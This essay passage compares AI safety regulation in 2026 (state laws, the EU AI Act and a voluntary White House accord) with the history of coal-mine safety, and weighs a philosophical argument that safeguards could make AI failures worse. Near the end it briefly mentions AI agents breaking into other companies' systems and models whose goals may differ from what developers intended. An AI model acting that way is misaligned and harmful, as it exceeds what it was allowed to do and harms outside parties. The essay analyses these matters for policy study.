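
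The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies agreed on dates in December, but none is a deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

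| Measure | Status | Main duties for large developers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
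| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Test models; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 2 August 2025 for new models; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls | Promised by 31 December 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Set minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Promised by 31 January 2027 |

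The binding laws allow very different fines. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion. The European Commission can fine the same company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million. The European fine could exceed the cost of many safeguards, while New York's deters mainly through bad publicity.

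The state laws let each company write its own framework, much as the mines Act of 1855 let each colliery draft its own special rules. This avoids the mistake of requiring the wrong equipment, but a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Independent audits could expose weak frameworks, but Illinois will not require such audits until 2028.

Even so, lawmakers have acted much faster on AI than they did on coal mines. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California's law took effect just over three years later. British coal owners faced no general rule on ventilation until 1855, almost forty years after the Davy lamp arrived.

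Some developers have also asked for stricter laws, whereas leading coal owners attacked even the weak Act of 1850. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to the outline in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), these include risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. A rule that binds every developer would remove the advantage a rival gains by being less careful, so a company can sincerely want one for commercial reasons.

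### Whether safeguards permit more dangerous AI

The Davy lamp let owners reopen gassy pits, and AI safeguards may similarly let developers build or release more powerful systems. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could be harmful for this reason.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it is kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

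1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Suppose that without a safeguard AI fails this year and kills 10,000 people. With it, the failure comes three years later. If AI's power to do harm doubles every year, that failure kills 80,000. The safeguard is worth having only if it has a good enough chance *q* of preventing the failure altogether:

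80,000 × (1 − *q*) < 10,000

So *q* must be more than 87.5 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which is how an optimist would reject the first premise. Their reasons are that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes pull ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they are far from making one certain.

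Another answer is to make failures less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab one to slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues concede that such a measure could be a great idea, but they expect AI measures that limit damage to suffer from the same human weaknesses as those that prevent it.

A third group of replies considers everything that happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill more people, but we should obviously save the village anyway. They answer that later AI disasters, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, are not certain, and that an early disaster might frighten people into preventing the next one.

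The argument therefore depends heavily on what people do after a first failure. If AI development continued and the larger failure happened anyway, 90,000 people would die without the safeguard and 80,000 with it. The history of coal mining provides some evidence for both sides. The Felling explosion of 1812 led to the search for a safety lamp, but there was another explosion at the same colliery the next year.

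The third premise is more plausible for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic's framework requires specific safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, so better classifiers can allow the company to release a stronger model. Parental controls, by contrast, hardly make it easier to build a more powerful AI. Even where safeguards do lead to stronger models, developers could limit how quickly models improve while they add safeguards, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

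Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of AI safeguards is lost to risk compensation. In any case, risk compensation is a different problem from delay, because it affects how much good a safeguard does once a developer adopts it. None of the delays described above happened because a developer feared that a safeguard would make AI too powerful.

### Other differences between the two industries

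Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, whereas England and Wales had about 1,200 collieries around 1850. News of a safeguard can reach all the leading developers in a day, and a government can summon their heads to a single meeting. This should make adoption faster than it was in coal. But each developer's choice matters far more, because anyone in the world can misuse a popular model with weak safeguards, whereas a colliery without safety lamps endangered its own miners. If a developer releases a model for download, it cannot later add safeguards to the copies people already have.

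Frequent deaths made the danger of coal mining hard to deny. British coal mines had about 82 fatal explosions a year in the 1850s, so anyone counting them would soon have noticed if a new precaution halved the number. The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe would occur on average once in twenty years, and a safeguard halves that rate. The chance of ten years without one rises only from about 61 to 78 per cent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked. The rarity of such events favours delay, because a developer that goes without the safeguard will probably see no catastrophe for years. This does not apply to harms that have already happened and led to lawsuits, such as suicides and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

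Davy could hold his lamp in explosive gas and see whether the gas outside caught fire. Researchers can test a classifier in a similar way by paying people to attack it, but they have no such test of whether a very capable model has the goals its developers intended. The public may have to wait longer for protection, though much of that wait would not count as delay in adoption. Uncertainty can also give a developer a respectable excuse for not acting, as French experts' doubts about coal dust did for mine owners.

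Unlike coal mining, which mostly killed miners, AI mostly endangers people outside the companies that make it. Miners knew a good deal about the danger and could strike or petition Parliament, but until the 1880s most of them had no vote and the courts gave them little help. The public can vote and sue, and politicians of any party can win support by protecting children. This difference should speed up safeguards against harm to users. It helps much less when a criminal uses AI to hurt a stranger, because the victim may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone whose model it was.
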